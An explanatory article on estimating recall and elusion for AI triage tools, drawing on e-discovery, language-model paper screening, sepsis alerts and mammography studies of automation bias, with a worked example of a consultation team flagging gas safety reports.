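Elusion can be low even when recall is poor, if relevant items are rare. For a tool with 90% recall, 0.24% of the unflagged responses are safety reports. A tool that flagged nothing would still have an elusion of just 2%, because only 2% of all responses are safety reports. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, 1% of a collection is relevant, and a test shows that the missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so recall could be as low as 50%. The team should convert elusion into recall before deciding whether the tool is good enough.

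Teams can also spoil a test sample by using it to revise the tool. Suppose the two reports in the sample both call an alarm a "detector", so the team adds that word to the tool's instructions. The tool now flags both reports and makes no more errors on the sample. But the team has fixed only the errors it happened to see, so it needs a new sample to estimate how many others remain.

Researchers who test language models face the same problem with prompts. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a sensible precaution. The researchers used 28 records to check that a prompt ran properly, for instance that the models processed every record and returned the right fields, but not to choose the wording that agreed best with human decisions.

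A team can compare several thresholds on one sample if it fixes the thresholds and the acceptable number of misses beforehand. It starts with the lowest threshold, which flags the most, raises it one step at a time until a test fails, and uses the last threshold that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this procedure accepts a threshold with too many misses at most 5% of the time, no matter how many thresholds the team tests. This is because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches wrongly passes.

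### Legal disclosure

Lawyers have worked on these problems for decades. In many lawsuits, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to find them.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) showed how badly lawyers can misjudge recall, the share of relevant documents their searches find. The study used almost 40,000 documents, held in IBM's search software for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals searched until the lawyers were satisfied that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents for each request.

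Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers without saying where the documents came from. Average recall on the 40 requests they measured was 20%, which is a maximum because the parts they didn't sample could have held more relevant documents. Average precision was 79%, so most of the documents the lawyers retrieved were useful, but they had no way to see the relevant documents their searches had missed, which were at least four-fifths of the total.

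Recall was low mainly because people couldn't predict the words that relevant documents would contain. Letting the lawyers run the searches themselves made no significant difference on the five requests where Blair and Maron tried it.

#### Continuous active learning

*Technology-assisted review* reduces the need to guess words, because the software learns from documents that people have already judged. In the version called continuous active learning, it keeps learning throughout the review:

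1. Lawyers find some relevant and irrelevant documents, for example with keyword searches, and label them.
2. The software learns from the labels and scores every unread document.
3. Lawyers read and label the documents with the highest scores.
4. The software learns from the new labels and scores the rest again.
5. The lawyers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they decide to stop.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this kind of process with manual review, using results from a 2009 TREC exercise with 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A University of Waterloo team used active learning on four requests for documents, and the company H5 used many precise queries on a fifth. Average recall was 76.7% and average precision was 84.7%, although people read at most 4.1% of the collection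 for any request. The Waterloo team spent about 118 hours on its four requests.

Grossman and Cormack concluded that these results were better than the exercise's human assessors would have achieved by reading everything. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the manual reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. The comparison may slightly overstate the software's advantage, because the teams could appeal against assessments they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer's ruling then counted as the correct answer. Still, it is good evidence that reading everything doesn't guarantee high recall.

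Any figure for recall is uncertain because assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. In earlier research that Grossman and Cormack cite, pairs of assessors judged the same documents and agreed on only 42% to 49% of those that at least one of them called relevant.

#### When to stop

Active learning doesn't need a fixed threshold, but the point where lawyers stop reading has the same effect. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, describe several existing rules. One stops the review when new batches contain far fewer relevant documents than earlier ones. It is easy to apply, but could end the review before the lawyers reach a group of relevant documents that use different words. Other rules estimate the total number of relevant documents, or continue the review until a statistical test shows that recall has reached a target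 such as 95%.

Fletcher and Stevenson argue that a recall target can be the wrong goal, because people usually read documents to decide something. Someone considering a patent application has to know whether anyone has published the idea before. One earlier publication is enough to answer that, so trying to find 95% of such publications would waste time.

Their alternative compares the cost of reading another document with how much it could improve the decision. Let *b* be the current probability that an earlier publication exists. Let *D*₁ be the difference in value between the right and wrong decisions if it does exist, and *D*₀ the difference if it doesn't. Knowing the truth would be worth

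*V* = min(*bD*₁, (1 − *b*)*D*₀)

because the person will already choose the option with the smaller expected loss, and that loss is all that perfect knowledge could save. If *r* is the chance that the next document is relevant, reading it is worth at most *rV*. The rule is to continue only while *rV* is greater than the cost of reading.

Suppose the right decision is worth £10,000 more than the wrong one either way, and reading a document costs £5. The searcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an earlier publication exists. After she reads the most promising results and finds nothing, *b* falls to 10%, so *V* is £1,000. If an earlier publication exists, there is a 10% chance that the next document is one. That makes *r* 1%, and reading the document is worth up to £10, so she continues. Further down the list, the 10% chance falls to 2%, so reading the next document is worth only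 up to £2, and she stops.

In experiments on patent searches and medical reviews, rules of this kind generally did better than recall targets after accounting for the cost of reading. This result depends on the costs and payoffs Fletcher and Stevenson chose, and the older rules weren't designed to maximise the same thing.

Either approach could suit the consultation team. If the minister only needs to know whether alarms of a certain make often fail, officials might stop after 30 similar reports. But if each report describes a home where gas may still be leaking, officials still need to see the reports after the first 30, so recall is the right goal.

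The elusion test works the same way when a language model replaces the older software, because the test treats the tool as a black box. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also apply it to systems that retrieve passages from a large collection and have a language model answer from them. Sampling the passages that the system didn't retrieve shows how much evidence never reached the model, but not whether the model ignored or contradicted the passages it received.

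### Language models that screen research papers

Researchers have measured language models most closely in systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. Reviewers first screen titles and abstracts, often thousands, to decide which papers to read in full. A relevant paper excluded at this stage is usually lost to the review.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human screeners on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. It mostly used two inexpensive models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.77.

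Recall varied a lot too. In one review of 162 papers, a researcher selected 31 and the models only 21, so their recall was at most 68%. In another review, of 445 papers, the models selected 43, including 30 of the 33 that the researcher wanted, for a recall of 91%. These numbers are small, and both reviews used one person's judgement as the reference, but a model that screens well for one review may not for the next.

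The models excluded some papers because they read a term too narrowly. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry. In other cases, the abstract left out a key term, and the models often rejected the paper, while human screeners tended to keep it in case it was relevant. The human screeners were in effect using a lower threshold when they were unsure.

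The models returned only "include" or "exclude", so there was no score to adjust, but the researchers could move the threshold by changing how they combined the models' votes. In the review of 445 papers, they accepted a paper only if all three models included it, which gave 43 papers. Accepting a paper if either of two models included it would have given 228, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Flash counted almost any paper that claimed relevance to industry as a study carried out in industry.

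Mäntylä and colleagues recommend checking that a model understands the review's key terms, running several models, and concentrating human checks on borderline papers. Nobody has yet tested whether following this advice raises recall. They also call on the research community to develop standards for using language models in reviews, which did not exist when they wrote in June 2026.

#### When several models agree

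Running several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on teamwork between people and AI and labelled each by the kind of evidence it provided, such as core evidence or background. They then had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose from the same labels without seeing the full papers. Each model labelled the set twice, once with the title, publication details and any available abstract, and once with notes from the original search added.

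Claude matched the full-text labels on 55 and 58 of the 86 papers, and GPT on 45 and 47. Giving every paper the most common label would have matched 42. The task was harder than ordinary screening because there were more than two labels, and the models had abstracts for only 40 papers. Judging by titles and abstracts, the researchers themselves had expected 74 papers to be core evidence, but 36 of those turned out not to be. Many of the models' errors were probably due to missing information in the material they were given.

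All four runs agreed on 53 papers and were wrong about 17 (32%) of them. All four also gave five of the 42 core papers a lesser label, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors. A team that checks its tool against a second model may therefore learn little about whether the tool is right, even if the two agree.

### Medical alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently, and it missed most of the cases it was supposed to find.

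*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the scores with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model produced alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the 31,484 stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert was weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis.

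Clinicians hadn't recognised this in routine use. Sánchez points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge the model's performance across a population. Staff could see the false alarms, which made up about seven in eight alerts, but the hospital would have had to check a sample of patients without alerts to find the cases the model missed. The model also added little to ordinary care. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

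Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's tool on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems, and it did better than the first version at all four. But when they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was only 13% to 26%. At that setting, 97% to 99% of patients without an alert didn't develop sepsis, even though the tool missed 40% of cases. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

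#### Choosing which errors to make

A newer tool, Sentinel, erred more often towards caution. It is an AI agent that reviews measurements from patients' home devices, such as blood pressure cuffs, looks up each patient's history and gives each reading one of four levels of urgency. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compared its ratings with the majority vote of three clinicians on 467 past readings. Sentinel rated the reading more urgent than the clinicians did in 22.5% of cases and less urgent in 8.1%.

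They also tested two simpler systems. One used fixed limits for each measurement, and the other looked for readings that were unusual for the patient. In the table, a reading counts as needing action if the clinicians wanted someone to contact the patient within 24 hours.

| System | Missed, of 104 readings that needed action | False alerts, of 363 that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 2 | 148 |
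| Sentinel | 12 | 52 |
| Unusual for the patient | 85 | 22 |

The fixed limits produced 10 fewer misses than Sentinel but 96 more false alerts. On these figures, they would be the better choice if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alert, which it could well be for a patient with heart failure. But this assumes that every false alert is equally harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier monitoring programmes failed because staff had too many alerts to deal with, and once staff are overloaded, each new alert makes the others harder to handle.

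The third system did badly because it learned what was normal for each patient. If someone's blood pressure was always dangerously high, another dangerous reading didn't stand out.

Sentinel may perform worse in practice than it did in this study. The researchers worked for the company that developed it, and they used old data instead of following patients. Two clinicians given the same reading chose the same level only 60% of the time, so some of Sentinel's apparent errors were probably reasonable judgements. Two doctors re-examined the 17 most serious cases of over-triage and decided that none was a clear mistake, but they could see Sentinel's reasoning during the review.

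Sentinel's answers also varied when the test was repeated. In a separate test, it gave the same answer five times in a row for 83 of 100 readings. A consultation team using a language model should therefore save the flags from a single run and sample the responses that run left unflagged, since another run could miss different ones.

### What a random sample can't catch

An elusion test counts all misses equally. Suppose one of the 20 missed reports describes a family in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. A random sample of 1,000 of the 8,500 unflagged responses has only a 12% chance of including it. The test could correctly show that recall is about 90% even though the team has missed the most important report.

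Severe cases may also be too rare to measure separately. Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 readings that clinicians considered emergencies, or 96%. With so few emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about 18%.

The team can reduce this problem by searching where severe misses are most likely. It could read every unflagged response that mentions a hospital or a death, whatever its score. It could also take separate samples from groups that the tool might handle badly, such as letters in Welsh or scans of handwriting. If a group makes up 1% of the responses, an ordinary sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of its letters, too few to reveal a problem unless the tool was missing a large share of them.

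A sample measures one version of a tool on one set of documents, so the result may not hold if either changes later. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a tool's performance can vary that much between hospitals, it may also change over time within one.

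The consultation tool might pass its test in the second week and then receive hundreds of letters about a new kind of boiler in the fifth. The supplier might also update the language model. The team should repeat the full test after any change to the model, prompt or threshold, and read a small sample of new unflagged responses every week. Finding no missed responses in a sample of 100 rules out an elusion above about 3%, so weekly checks would catch a collapse in the tool's performance but not a gradual decline.

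The calculations assume that officials recognise every safety report they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit of 25 missed reports rises to about 32, but the team can make this correction only if it knows what share officials recognise. Officials may also read a response less carefully when they know the tool didn't flag it. Blair and Maron avoided this problem by not telling the lawyers which documents came from the sample. The consultation team could similarly mix flagged and unflagged responses and hide the flags.

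Hiding the flags won't help find cases that both people and the tool miss. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Testing it against the same records couldn't reveal cases that clinicians had missed.

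A tenant might write that she gets headaches at home that clear up when she goes out. This is a common sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, but if the officials who labelled the tool's training examples didn't know that, neither they nor the tool would classify her letter as a safety report. A gas engineer who read part of the sample probably would.

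## Keeping readers alert to what the tool did not flag

Officials can test the tool with the flags hidden, but in everyday use they will know which responses it did not flag. Most of the evidence on how people react to that knowledge comes from radiology, especially breast cancer screening, where researchers can compare what readers reported with later diagnoses.

### How flags change the way people search

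A bright mark on an image draws the eye. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier work in which marks influenced people even after researchers told them to ignore the marks. This helps when the mark is on a cancer, but when the cancer is elsewhere in the image, people are more likely to miss it than they would be without the software.

In the consultation example with the lower threshold, 12% of flagged responses are safety reports, compared with 0.24% of unflagged ones, so it is reasonable to spend less time on an unflagged response. But officials may treat a low chance as no chance. An official who skims each unflagged response and decides that it contains no safety report will be right more than 99% of the time, and won't find out about the exceptions.

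Rarity makes this worse, because people searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before deciding they have found one. Before the tool sorted the responses, an official would come across a safety report in one of every 50, or about every two and a half hours of reading. Among the unflagged responses, it is one in 425, or about every 21 hours.

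### What happens when the software misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the tool had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

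On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Readers looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47). That change is much smaller than the drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

The marks were flags, since they pointed to a region and left the diagnosis to the reader, but each came with a score, which is closer to a verdict. The scores may explain why, oddly, readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women with AI on the cases with false marks (39%, up from 21% without it). In an example shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of ten readers saw something suspicious in a healthy woman's scan without AI, but only two did when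 the AI marked three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10. They may have found those low scores reassuring.

Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to call anyone back for tests, which would explain both results. Everyone did the round without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of seeing the cases again. With ten readers and so many planted errors, it also can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

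#### Wrong verdicts

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch and colleagues tested verdicts by giving radiologists suggested categories for mammograms. The categories came from BI-RADS, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some suggestions were wrong, but the first ten were all correct, to build trust.

Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category for 19.8% of images when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% in another condition, which RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* identifies as images with a correct suggestion. Moderately experienced readers scored 24.8% and 81.3%. The very experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, as described earlier, but still got most of those images wrong. The higher figures don't show how the radiologists would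 have done alone, and if correct suggestions improved their scores, the drop overstates the harm from wrong ones.

People may react similarly to bad advice from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount with either label.

#### A message instead of a mark

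Patterson and Kunar asked whether a message beside the image would cause fewer misses than a mark on it, since a message doesn't cover tissue or draw the eye to one spot. They ran four experiments with 152 student volunteers. Each volunteer practised recognising cancers and then judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software flagged 20 of those 30, but also 90 of the 270 normal images.

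In the first two experiments, the tool flagged only suspicious images, although it worded the flag as a verdict ("Cancer Present" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" in the other). In the last two, it gave a verdict on every image, labeling those that were not suspicious "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Overall, people still missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, so moving the signal off the image didn't solve the problem. They missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did. Showing "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others produced the fewest misses, with no significant increase in false alarms.

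None of the experiments had a group that read without software or a group that saw marks on the image, so they can't show whether messages are better than marks. It is also hard to explain why people missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images.

#### Reading a richer pile

Triage also affects people who read only the flagged items. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the set. They read all the mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, and the researchers compared both rounds with the decisions other radiologists made during ordinary screening.

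| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and, without realising it, began to call back more women. The comparison with the original radiologists is rough, because they were different people and could see each patient's earlier images and history. If the explanation is right, officials who read only flagged responses may start to see safety problems in ordinary complaints.

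The AI gave a positive or negative verdict as well as marks. Its threshold came from ordinary screening, where most women are healthy, and the verdicts shifted the radiologists' judgements back towards that standard. With the AI, they cleared many more healthy women and found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but they missed 39 they had found without it. Across the two reading positions, assessments changed from positive to negative 168 times, including 57 times when the woman had cancer, and from negative to positive only six times.

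#### How general is the problem?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. Taib's readers were experts doing a familiar task, though, and the effect was large. They knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they might have been more careful in a clinic.

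### Does the same thing happen with text?

A safety report in a letter may be easier for officials to spot than a small tumour in an image, because the writer usually states that something went wrong, while the tumour can look much like normal tissue. An official who reads every sentence will at least see the report, but one who skims, as people do after 400 letters without a safety report, may miss it.

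Direct tests with text are hard to find. The prescribing experiments mentioned earlier come closest, because people missed problems when the software failed to alert them. Highlighting can also make people less critical, as it did when students judged AI answers with highlighted facts, but those highlights came with an answer.

Two other experiments show that people often leave errors in text or data that they are supposed to check. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

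A consultation team could run the missing test itself by giving officials 300 responses containing 30 known safety reports, with flags on 20 of the reports and on some ordinary letters. Only half the officials would see the flags. If that half found fewer of the ten unflagged reports than the others did, the team would know that the flags were causing misses, and roughly how many.

### Reading low-scored items later, less or not at all

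The effect of an all-clear depends on whether people read the item just as carefully but later, read it less carefully, or do not read it.

Notification software under the US triage rule is supposed to change only when a scan is read. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres, where software looked for a blocked large artery in brain scans and messaged the treatment team when it found one. Treatment started about 11 minutes sooner among 243 patients. The trial was large enough to measure the time saved but not whether patients recovered better. If staff do read every scan, one with a blockage the software missed is still read as usual, but without the benefit of an alert.

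#### One reader instead of two

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, tested a way to reduce the reading radiologists do. Usually, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains.

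*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the measured 44% reduction in workload. The AI group still had the higher detection rate, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

The completed trial also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. These are the best evidence of what readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse, though it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths or how many harmless cancers were treated.

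MASAI shows that a screening programme can read low-scored items less without missing more cancers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of triage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave radiologists decision support. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection by itself, so the software's marks on suspicious areas probably explain much of the increase in detection. A consultation team that copied the triage without the marks might get a worse result.

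#### No reader at all

Some software clears normal chest X-rays without a doctor looking at them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and estimated that the software caught 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. The share it could clear ranged from 15% to 99.8%. Only two studies tested software on X-rays as they came in, and the review rated five of the 11 at high risk of bias.

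The two largest studies of general populations show again why elusion can be misleading. In a Russian study led by Vasilev, software cleared 315,491 X-rays, of which 290 were abnormal, an elusion of 0.09%. In an Indian study, software cleared 1,010,825, of which 1,011 were abnormal, or 0.10%. But so few people in the Indian study had abnormal X-rays that those 1,011 were a third of all the abnormal ones.

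The review's figures for the Russian software, 99.9% recall with no false alarms, are suspicious because they would mean that 45% of people at a routine check had an abnormal X-ray. The review puts the usual rate at 1% to 20%. The calculation may have counted every X-ray that the software left for a doctor as abnormal, which would overstate recall.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that this software is ready for clinical use. Researchers in breast screening are more cautious. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 26 studies that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation based on 30,724 past examinations. Sending only the high-risk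 ones to radiologists would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

### A warning after the reader has decided

The German PRAIM programme used AI both before and after radiologists read an examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. In that viewer, software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious ones, a "safety net" stayed hidden until a radiologist had judged the examination to be unsuspicious. It then displayed a warning, showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

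| Safety net, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software judged the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Some of them might have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read each examination. Radiologists rejected about half of the warnings. The counts include only cancers that screening found, so they can't show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

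#### The "normal" label

Software labelled 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with no label. They still sent 8,032 of the examinations labelled normal for group discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

The researchers also ran the software on the control group without showing radiologists the results, which allows a rough test of whether seeing the label made radiologists less alert. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when they could see the label and 2.3 when they couldn't. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20, so the label may have caused them to miss about 16.

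Other explanations are possible. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed. Radiologists also called back a slightly larger share of women when they could see the label (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest they had stopped looking. Even if the label caused 16 misses, the safety net contributed up to 204 diagnoses.

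Overall, after adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that much of the precise evidence for higher detection comes from non-randomised studies like this one, where differences between groups could produce the same increase. But MASAI, a randomised trial, found an increase at least as large.

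PRAIM also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in practice. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations in the same way, but a higher share of those would contain cancer, which could change how radiologists judge them.

### When to show the flag

A possible lesson from the safety net is that people should read first and see the tool's opinion afterwards. Patterson and Kunar report that this was already standard practice with older mammogram software, and that readers in laboratory studies found more cancers this way than when the software's marks were visible from the start. PRAIM had no group that saw the same warnings from the start, so it can't show how much the timing contributed.

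Reading first doesn't remove the tool's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, once alone and once with an AI estimate. In 7% of consultations, experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common but seemed to make the errors larger. The experts were shown the AI's own estimate, and a warning that only prompts the reader to look again might do less damage.

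Another option is never to show the reader the AI's result. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's score. If the score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything, so the AI could add a case but could not lead a reader to dismiss one.

Both methods require someone to read everything first, which would take the consultation team 400 hours it doesn't have. The team can still use them within each response an official opens. For example, the homeowner's letter about a neighbour's alarm ends by mentioning a flue venting into the loft. The tool could hide its highlights until the official has recorded whether the letter reports a safety problem. If she chooses "no", it could show her the sentence about the flue. If the highlights were visible from the start, she might look only at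 the sentence about carbon monoxide.

### What to show on unflagged items

It is probably safest to leave unflagged responses unlabelled. Patterson and Kunar's volunteers missed more cancers when the software commented on every image. The consultation dashboard should therefore avoid marking unflagged responses with a green tick or the words "No safety issue". A blank space leaves open whether a response raises a safety issue, though officials will still learn that it means the tool did not flag one.

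Patterson and Kunar also cite an experiment in which people relied on the software less when researchers described it as more fallible. The team could put its latest elusion result at the top of the dashboard, such as "Missed about 1 in 10 safety reports in last week's test". This is more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because officials can see from it that there are reports left to find.

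Readers may not use such numbers well, however. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, gave 28 radiologists the prevalence of cancer, the accuracy of a hypothetical system and its yes/no result for a mammogram that they couldn't see. The radiologists then estimated the chance of cancer. Suppose the prevalence is 0.5%, and the system catches 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. The chance of cancer after a positive result is then

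(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

The radiologists' estimates averaged 30 percentage points too high across all cases, and prevalence did not significantly affect them. The radiologists considered the system's false-alarm rate when the result was positive but not when it was negative. They also gave estimates above zero after a negative result from a system that never missed a cancer, so misjudging the numbers doesn't always make people complacent. A short statement of how many reports the tool missed is probably easier to use than a set of percentages.

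Dratsch has suggested showing the AI's confidence in each output. A confidence score could help with doubtful flags, but a low score may also falsely reassure readers, as may have happened in the eye-tracking study. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports 93% sensitivity for a system that shows radiologists how reliable its reading is. That figure alone doesn't show whether the display made them more alert to findings the system missed.

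#### Marks on the page

Marks can improve detection when they are in the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions. RSNA (2025) reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. This leaves less attention for the rest of the mammogram, which becomes a problem if the cancer is in an unmarked area.

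No experiment here compares a mark on a document with a flag beside its title. The team could leave short letters unmarked, since an official can read 60 words as quickly as she can check a highlight. But without marks, she would probably not reach page 70 of a 90-page submission. For documents that long, the tool could mark passages after she has looked through the contents and chosen sections to read herself.

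### Second readers and planted reports

A second reader helps most when she makes different mistakes from the first. If each of two officials recognises 80% of safety reports and their errors are independent, together they recognise

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

If both officials see the same flags, they are likely to miss some of the same reports, and the second reading will add less. The second official should therefore read without seeing the flags or her colleague's decision.

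People can be better at correcting an AI's errors than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. But the AI made more errors than the human first readers, and before adjusting for this, the final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first.

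Having a second official read everything would double the reading time. MASAI used second readers where the score was high, which makes sense for difficult cases but does nothing for reports with low scores. The consultation team could have a second official read 100 of the 500 unflagged responses in its sample, which takes five hours, and count the safety reports that only one of the two officials recognised.

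Planting known safety reports among the unflagged responses would make such reports less rare. A sample of 500 unflagged responses contains about one real report. If the team adds 20 from earlier consultations, the prevalence rises from 0.24% to about 4%, and an official comes across a report roughly every 75 minutes. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to expect her to stay more alert, but none of these experiments tested whether planted items keep readers alert. The results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that she might also raise more false alarms.

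Planted reports have another use, even if they don't make anyone more alert. If officials recognise 16 of the 20, the team can estimate that they recognise about 80% of reports, a figure it needs to correct the elusion test. The planted reports have to look like the other letters, and the team must remove them before counting anything for the minister. It should also tell officials that the pile contains test letters, but not which ones, so that they don't feel tricked.

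### How many false alarms to allow

Taib and colleagues recommend setting AI thresholds to avoid misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this shouldn't mean showing more marks, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. But a lower threshold also produces more marks, so the two aims conflict unless the model improves.

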